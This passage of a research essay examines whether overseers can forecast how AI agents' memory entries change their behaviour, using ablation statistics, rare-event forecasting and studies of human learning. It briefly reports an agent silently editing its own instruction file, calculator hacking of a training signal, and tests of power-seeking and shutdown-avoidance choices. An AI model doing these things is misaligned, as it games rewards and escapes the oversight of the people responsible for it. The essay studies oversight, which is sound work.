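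Until someone runs such a study, the best guide is how people respond to other texts. The gap between confidence and accuracy seems most likely to carry over. When Hong and Roth showed volunteers a model's explanation of its answer, their confidence rose sharply, but their accuracy rose by only two points. A memory entry is also a fluent sentence that seems to give the reason for an agent's behavior, so overseers may well be more confident than they should be after reading one. The parallel isn't exact, because an explanation comes after the answer it describes, whereas a memory entry can cause the agent's later behavior.

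The results on instruction files also apply to memory entries that state a plain rule, if the software puts those entries in the context. People can probably predict that the agent will obey the rule, but not whether obeying it will improve the agent's work. Fewer of these results apply to entries that describe something instead of giving a command. *Decision Context* reports that agents followed explicit rules more consistently than descriptions of past corrections. A description such as "The user dislikes long test runs" leaves the agent more room for interpretation than a rule such as "Run only the tests for the files you changed."

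In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the same reckless advice had a large effect on Gemini when it appeared as earlier answers and almost none when it appeared as reference documents. This suggests another difficulty for an overseer, who reads the entries in a memory file or settings page in a different form from the one the model receives, and may not know whether the software will introduce them as instructions, background or past conversation.

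Studies of whether people can tell when a model will be right are much less useful here, because they don't measure how a text changes the model's behavior.

### Is readable memory easier to oversee than changed weights?

There is still a good argument for keeping what an agent learns in text. An overseer can read a memory file, compare it with earlier versions, and delete it to test what happens without it, whereas nobody can read a lesson out of the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly describes the weights as a frozen, lossy compression of the training data and places the safeguards for stored logs, profiles and documents in explicit layers that people can audit. The objection is that the overseer needs to know an entry's effect, and reading it reveals only its content.

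Text is easier to read than weights, provided the product shows all of it. But a memory entry is the agent's account of a conversation, and Chen and colleagues' audit found that it may misreport what the user said. An overseer needs the original conversation to check it.

Comparing versions of a file works well if someone keeps the old ones. Shambaugh's post links to a comparison of SOUL.md with the standard file that comes with OpenClaw, so any reader can see which lines differ. Nobody could say when those lines had changed, because the operator had no record of the edits. Ordinary software that logs every edit would easily fix this. Grid-Mind writes out a readable list of its saved studies each time it adds one, and such software could log that list. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights, but the result is a long list of changed numbers.

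Deleting a memory entry may not remove all its effects. Ding and colleagues describe deletion as "a retrieval edit, not an erasure", because a deleted record can survive in summaries or other stores that the software built from it. Actions that the agent has already taken also remain. In the runs by Xu and colleagues, the helpful Mem0 entries had typically been in memory for 40 to 53 tasks by the time the agent used them. An entry that old has had time to influence others, which stay in memory after it is deleted. A company that has kept the previous version of a model's weights can restore it exactly, but then loses everything else the model learned in between. An operator can do the same with a memory folder, but only with a saved copy.

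The strongest point in favor of text is that an overseer can test its effect by removing one sentence and running the same tasks again. This takes far less compute than retraining a model without a few of its examples, but it helps only overseers who do it. MJ Rathbun's operator, who by their own account gave the agent very little guidance, did not run such a test.

An overseer can read a memory entry without being able to forecast its effect, but this doesn't show that weights would be easier to oversee, since an overseer can't read the content or the effect from them. How much reading the content helps depends on the decision. If an entry is private, or if the user says "I never agreed to that", the overseer can delete it without forecasting what the agent would have done. Reading helps least with a line like "Don't stand down", which can't be true or false, so the only reason to keep or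 delete it is what it makes the agent do.

Text also makes it easy to change an agent often. A company trains and tests a new version of a model before releasing it, and the weights then stay the same until the next release. But an agent with memory can rewrite its notes after every session, and usually nobody tests the result. According to the last line of MJ Rathbun's file, the file was the agent's own "to evolve". The agent's edits would have been easier to inspect than a change in weights, but that didn't help an operator who didn't know when the agent had made them.

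## What predicts an entry's effect better than reading it?

An overseer can find out what a memory entry does by running the agent with and without it. This doesn't require skill at predicting the model's behavior, but it takes many runs, which cover only the situations someone chose to test. Researchers have developed methods that could fill some of these gaps, though mostly for other kinds of prediction.

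### Running the agent with and without the entry

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether "The user dislikes long test runs" makes the agent hand over untested code more often. They choose tasks of the kind the agent usually gets, such as past repairs to the same program, and decide beforehand what counts as untested code. Then they run every task several times with the entry in the context and equally often without it, and compare the two rates. The number of runs they need in each condition is roughly

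n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the rates with and without the entry. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 3% rate takes about 765 runs per condition, or 1,530 in total. Detecting the rise from 4% to 9% in the invented example about skipped tests would take about 380 runs per condition.

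These numbers are for an entry that is always in the context. If the software retrieves it in only 40% of sessions, the average effect shrinks to 40% of its size and the overseer needs about six times as many runs to measure it. Putting the entry in every time and multiplying the result by the retrieval rate takes fewer runs.

The cost of 1,530 runs depends on the agent. In the experiment with three memory systems, Xu and colleagues paid less than half a cent per attempt without memory and up to 1.8 cents with it. At those prices, the ablation would cost between $7 and $27. At a dollar per attempt, it would cost $1,530. Someone would also have to find suitable tasks and check the results.

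An overseer also has a better chance of seeing an entry's effect on a specific action, such as skipping tests, than on the overall success rate. Xu and colleagues' agent solved between 71.8% and 75.0% of its tasks in four runs without memory, and all 16 runs with memory fell inside that range. If a whole memory system makes no visible difference to the success rate, a single entry won't either.

Entries can also change one another's effects. A store of 20 entries has 190 pairs, and removing each pair in its own set of 765 runs would take about 145,000 runs. Including or omitting each entry at random in every run needs fewer. The same 1,530 runs then provide about 765 with and 765 without each of the 20 entries, although the agent usually works with only about half of its memory. Xu and colleagues' Causal Memory Policy similarly randomizes which entries an agent receives. Even if none of the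 20 entries has an effect, an overseer who tests each one at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm.

### What a clean record can show

An agent that never does something in 300 runs may still do it close to 1% of the time. A behavior with rate p is absent from all 300 runs with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. Statisticians approximate this with the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/n after n runs without a case. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same problem in medical research, where it concerns complications that haven't occurred yet.

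*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) gives an example in which the researchers knew that an event's exact rate was 1 in 70. They ran 256 trials and never saw the event, which happens about 2.5% of the time at that rate. Resampling the observed results, a common way to estimate uncertainty, then gave an error band of zero width, because it can't produce an event that never occurred in the trials. A different calculation put the upper limit at 1.48%, just above the true 1.43%.

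A memory entry can matter even if it changes behavior in fewer than 1% of sessions. An agent that does something harmful in 0.5% of sessions will do it about 500 times in 100,000 sessions, but 300 test runs would have a 22% chance of showing no cases.

### Testing on real conversations

An overseer who writes the test tasks will leave out situations that nobody thought of. MJ Rathbun's operator might have tested the agent on hundreds of bugs without ever including a case where a maintainer rejects its code. One remedy is to take the test situations from real use.

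In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI to predict how new models would behave after release. They took anonymized ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts before looking at the rates in real use, although they had changed the method after the model's release.

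They expected to beat a baseline forecast that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Their forecasts were better on 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was no better. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their forecasts were better on 8 of 11 categories, and where it had changed less, on 3 of 9. The largest error was on calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training signal, which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found in 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real settings. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

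An overseer could replay an agent's logged sessions in the same way, with and without one entry. This would be harder than replaying chats, because the files and websites the agent used may have changed since. A forecast of no effect will probably be hard to beat, since the agent in Xu and colleagues' experiment acted, on average, on only 0.4% to 4.1% of the entries in a delivery, depending on the setup.

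The overseer also has to run the ablation again after each model update, because the same sentence can then have a different effect.

### Forecasting behavior that the tests never showed

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that simulations such as replaying conversations lose resolution as events become rarer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to forecast rare events from tests in which they never happened.

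Their method uses the probability that each query leads to the behavior, which they call its elicitation probability. Two queries may both produce a refusal when a tester tries them once, although one would produce a harmful answer once in ten thousand tries and the other once in a billion. For a fixed piece of text, researchers with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate this without waiting for it to appear. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score,

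score = −log(−log p)

and plot the ten highest scores against how rare such scores are among the test queries. On a logarithmic scale of rarity, the points often lie close to a straight line, and they extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose that 1 test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has at least one in ten thousand. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so the logarithm moves a third of the way to zero when the query is ten times as rare. If that continues, the next two values are −6.1 and −4.1. This gives a forecast of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, although no test query had a probability near either of these.

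In tests of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a model look safer than it is.

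One of their experiments is fairly close to the problem an overseer faces. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. From samples of 100 to 1,000 system prompts, they forecast the highest probability the model would give the bad option across 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. On questions where no sampled prompt had made the bad option more likely than the other, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The questions were artificial.

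A company that runs 100,000 agents, each with its own memory, could use this method to estimate how bad the worst memory is likely to be, but not to find which agent has it. To study one entry, an overseer would have to compare separate forecasts for sessions with and without that entry. Since each forecast is often off by a factor of several or more, only a very large effect would show up.

The method also assumes that the test queries include the kinds that cause the worst behavior. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested this on real user prompts that a public data set marks as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. If a rare kind of input produces the worst results and the test set contains none of it, the line describes only the other inputs, and no forecaster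 who sees only those can do much better. For example, if an agent behaves badly only after a rejection, a test set of ordinary bug reports would miss that behavior.

Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models to make their failures follow the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then mathematically corrects for the change. Both methods need access to the model's inner workings, which an overseer of a commercial agent doesn't have.

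### Entries that state their status, scope and expiry

The overseer can also change how the agent stores its memory. An entry could record whether it is still current, which situations it covers and when it expires. Two studies from October 2026 tested such records, but they measured whether systems handle memory correctly, not whether people can predict what an agent will do.

PLACE, introduced in *Memory, Know Your Place* (Hu, Shuai and Chien, 2026), adds two sets of rules to Mem0. The writing rules update the status of stored facts, for example by replacing an old flight time, and check that the store has changed. The reading rules let the model see only entries whose subject, scope, time and status fit the question. The researchers tested each set alone and both together on a scripted series of four conversations, using two small models with 3 and 7 billion weights. In the table, state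 correctness is an F1 score for the stored facts, and joint success means that the stored facts, the facts shown to the model and the answer are all right.

| Rules in use | State correctness, 7B | Joint success, 7B | State correctness, 3B | Joint success, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.488 | 0% | 0.414 | 0% |
| Writing only | 1.000 | 41.7% | 1.000 | 35.4% |
| Reading only | 0.488 | 0% | 0.414 | 0% |
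| Both | 1.000 | 66.7% | 1.000 | 62.5% |

Hu and colleagues also asked 48 questions twice, changing only irrelevant history. With the writing rules alone, the change altered the larger model's answers to 12.5% of the questions and the smaller model's to 8.3%. With both sets of rules, it altered none, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The larger model's answers were somewhat less accurate with both sets of rules than with the writing rules alone (0.713 against 0.793).

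The perfect scores for stored facts depend on the generous assumption that the user supplies each update in a trusted, structured form. The system didn't have to infer updates from conversation. The assistants that Chen and colleagues tested did, and they turned ignored suggestions into preferences.

Even so, rules like these would probably make some forecasts easier. If the software withholds an entry marked "for calls with Leah only" from every other call, an overseer who knows nothing about the model can predict that the entry won't affect a call with Priya. When models had to apply that limit themselves, most did not. The entry's effect on calls with Leah is as hard to forecast as before.

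The task in *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) was closer to a forecast. Before retrieving anything, a model estimated the probability that the store held outdated content about a question's subject, such as a plan the user had cancelled. It saw only a summary listing the store's subjects and the number of active, superseded, retracted and expired records. Each of 148 questions came with three versions of the store. In one example, the user asks what to expect on their next trip to Carnival in Brazil, and one version holds a current plan, one a cancelled plan and one no plan.

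GPT-4.1 mini and Haiku 4.5 each reached an AUC of 0.76, where guessing gets 0.5. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 reached 0.84 to 0.85. A simple program that compared the question with the listed names reached 0.77. The default summary named only the superseded subjects. When it also named the retracted and expired ones, Opus 5's AUC rose to 0.91 and the program's to 0.88.

The information in the store can therefore matter as much as the model or program that reads it. In a separate comparison, Mullick and Tüzün replaced the accurate summary with one built from the status records of an existing memory system, FR-Bank. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 0.73 to 0.60, Haiku 4.5's from 0.82 to 0.71 and the program's from 0.75 to 0.59. A better reader did help when the list of names was long. With 60 names, the program's score dropped by 0.18, while Luna's and Sol's dropped by only 0.06 to 0.07.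 All the stores were synthetic, and the researchers left open whether a better judgment about the store leads to a better answer.

### A second model as forecaster

Strong models predicted GPT-4's yes/no answers better than students did, so a second model is an obvious candidate for predicting the effects of entries. It can read every entry in a large store along with the original conversations. Researchers could also train it on the results of earlier ablations, much as Levy and colleagues trained a copy of a model to predict the original's behavior.

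Without such training, the second model has the same problem as the overseer, because it reads the entry but has no information about how the agent's weights will respond. Xu and colleagues' method, MemLens, avoids this problem by estimating how much each entry contributes to the answers of a small stand-in model. The method works to the extent that the stand-in and the agent respond to text in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that the same reckless advice changed Gemini's behavior but not GPT-5.5's, so a stand-in could easily miss an effect or predict one that doesn't occur.

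A second model may be more useful for deciding what to test. Ablating 20 entries one at a time, with 1,530 runs each, takes 30,600 runs. Testing only the two entries the model ranks as most likely to have an effect takes 3,060. The overseer should also ablate a few entries the model predicted would have no effect, to check for effects it missed.

### Do people improve when they see the results?

An overseer could write down a forecast before each ablation and compare it with the result. Mullick and Tüzün did something similar, recording 106 predictions before the runs that tested them. About a third (34) were wrong, even though the two had designed the experiments themselves, which suggests that forecasts by less expert overseers would need checking too.

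Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju provide the best evidence on how people learn from a model's results.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated AI for three tasks: checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. The AI had a fixed accuracy on each task. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which reanalyzes the data, participants saw an answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was correct and then reported how accurate they expected the AI to be. They did this ten times per task.

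Feedback moved their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence) prescribes. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. When someone's final belief on one task was 10 points higher, their starting belief on the next was 3 to 4 points higher. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* also found that people still had an incomplete picture of an AI's strengths and weaknesses after watching it work.

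Teaching people about a model's weak points may work faster. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions, taught them descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then asked about the same questions again. Eighteen predicted the model's failures better afterwards. An earlier study with the same material found no benefit, but it measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help, and someone can recognize that a model will fail without knowing the answer.

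The improvement was uneven. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They saw the same questions twice, and no group took the second test without the lesson, so the study can't separate the effect of teaching from that of practice.

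*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) compared people who received feedback with people who did not. Those who received it got better at telling whether a person or a model had written a text, while the others showed no significant improvement. Recognizing a model's writing is a different skill from predicting its behavior, but the result shows that feedback can teach people about models when each answer is clearly right or wrong.

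Feedback on a memory entry is rarely that clear. Suppose an overseer thinks it equally likely that an entry raises the rate of skipped tests from 4% to 9% or leaves it at 4%. Each time the agent runs the tests, the overseer should lower the odds of an effect by only about 5%, because the agent runs them 91% of the time if the entry has an effect and 96% of the time if it doesn't. It takes 13 such runs in a row to halve the odds, and someone who reacts half as strongly as Bayes' rule prescribes would need about 26. Overseers will probably learn more from rates measured in ablations than from watching the agent work.

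### An experiment that would settle the question

In a direct test, researchers would ask overseers to forecast the effects of entries, then compare the forecasts with the results of ablations. They would use perhaps 200 entries that agents wrote during real work. Since most entries probably do nothing, the researchers would add some that a pilot suggests have an effect, and report the two groups separately. For each entry, they would fix the model, the tasks and one behavior to count, such as skipping tests or buying something without asking.

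Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 runs in each of the two conditions, so 200 entries would need 80,000 runs. That would cost $800 at one cent per run, or $80,000 at one dollar. The study would miss small effects, but if people can't foresee a doubling of the rate, they are unlikely to foresee smaller changes.

Each overseer would read an entry and give two probabilities for the behavior, one without the entry and one with it. The difference would be the predicted effect. Asking for both would show whether a person misjudged the agent in general or the entry in particular. Some overseers would see only the entry, some would also see the conversation it came from, and some would also learn the measured rate without the entry. Half of each group would see the ablation results after every batch of forecasts. Everyone would finish by forecasting a batch of new entries, to test whether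 what they learned from feedback carries over.

Two competitors would make forecasts for the same entries. One always predicts no effect, and the other is a strong model that reads the same material as the overseers. As Williams and colleagues did, the researchers would fix all the forecasts before looking at the results. They could then calculate

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average squared error) / (average squared error of predicting no effect)

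where the error is the difference between the predicted and measured effect. A positive skill means that the forecaster did better than someone who ignored the entries. With 200 runs per condition, a measured effect can easily be off by 3 or 4 points by chance. This adds the same expected amount to every forecaster's squared error, so the researchers should estimate it and subtract it before calculating skill.

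An overseer can have negative skill and still find most of the harmful entries. Suppose that 5 of 100 entries raise the rate of a harmful action by 10 points and the rest do nothing. Predicting no effect for every entry has an average squared error of 5. An overseer who correctly forecasts four of the five harmful entries, but also predicts a 10-point rise for ten harmless ones, has an error of 11, so their skill is negative. Yet deleting those ten harmless entries may remove little useful memory. The study should therefore also record which entries each overseer would delete, and measure how much harm this prevents and how much useful memory it removes.

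How heavily a scoring rule penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates can change which forecaster scores best. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating very rare outputs of tiny models. A method that tended to overestimate could win when they penalized underestimates heavily, and one with less bias often won when they penalized both about equally. Their scoring rule makes this balance adjustable and, unlike some common rules for rare events, stays finite when a forecaster answers zero. This matters for overseers, who will often answer zero and sometimes be wrong.
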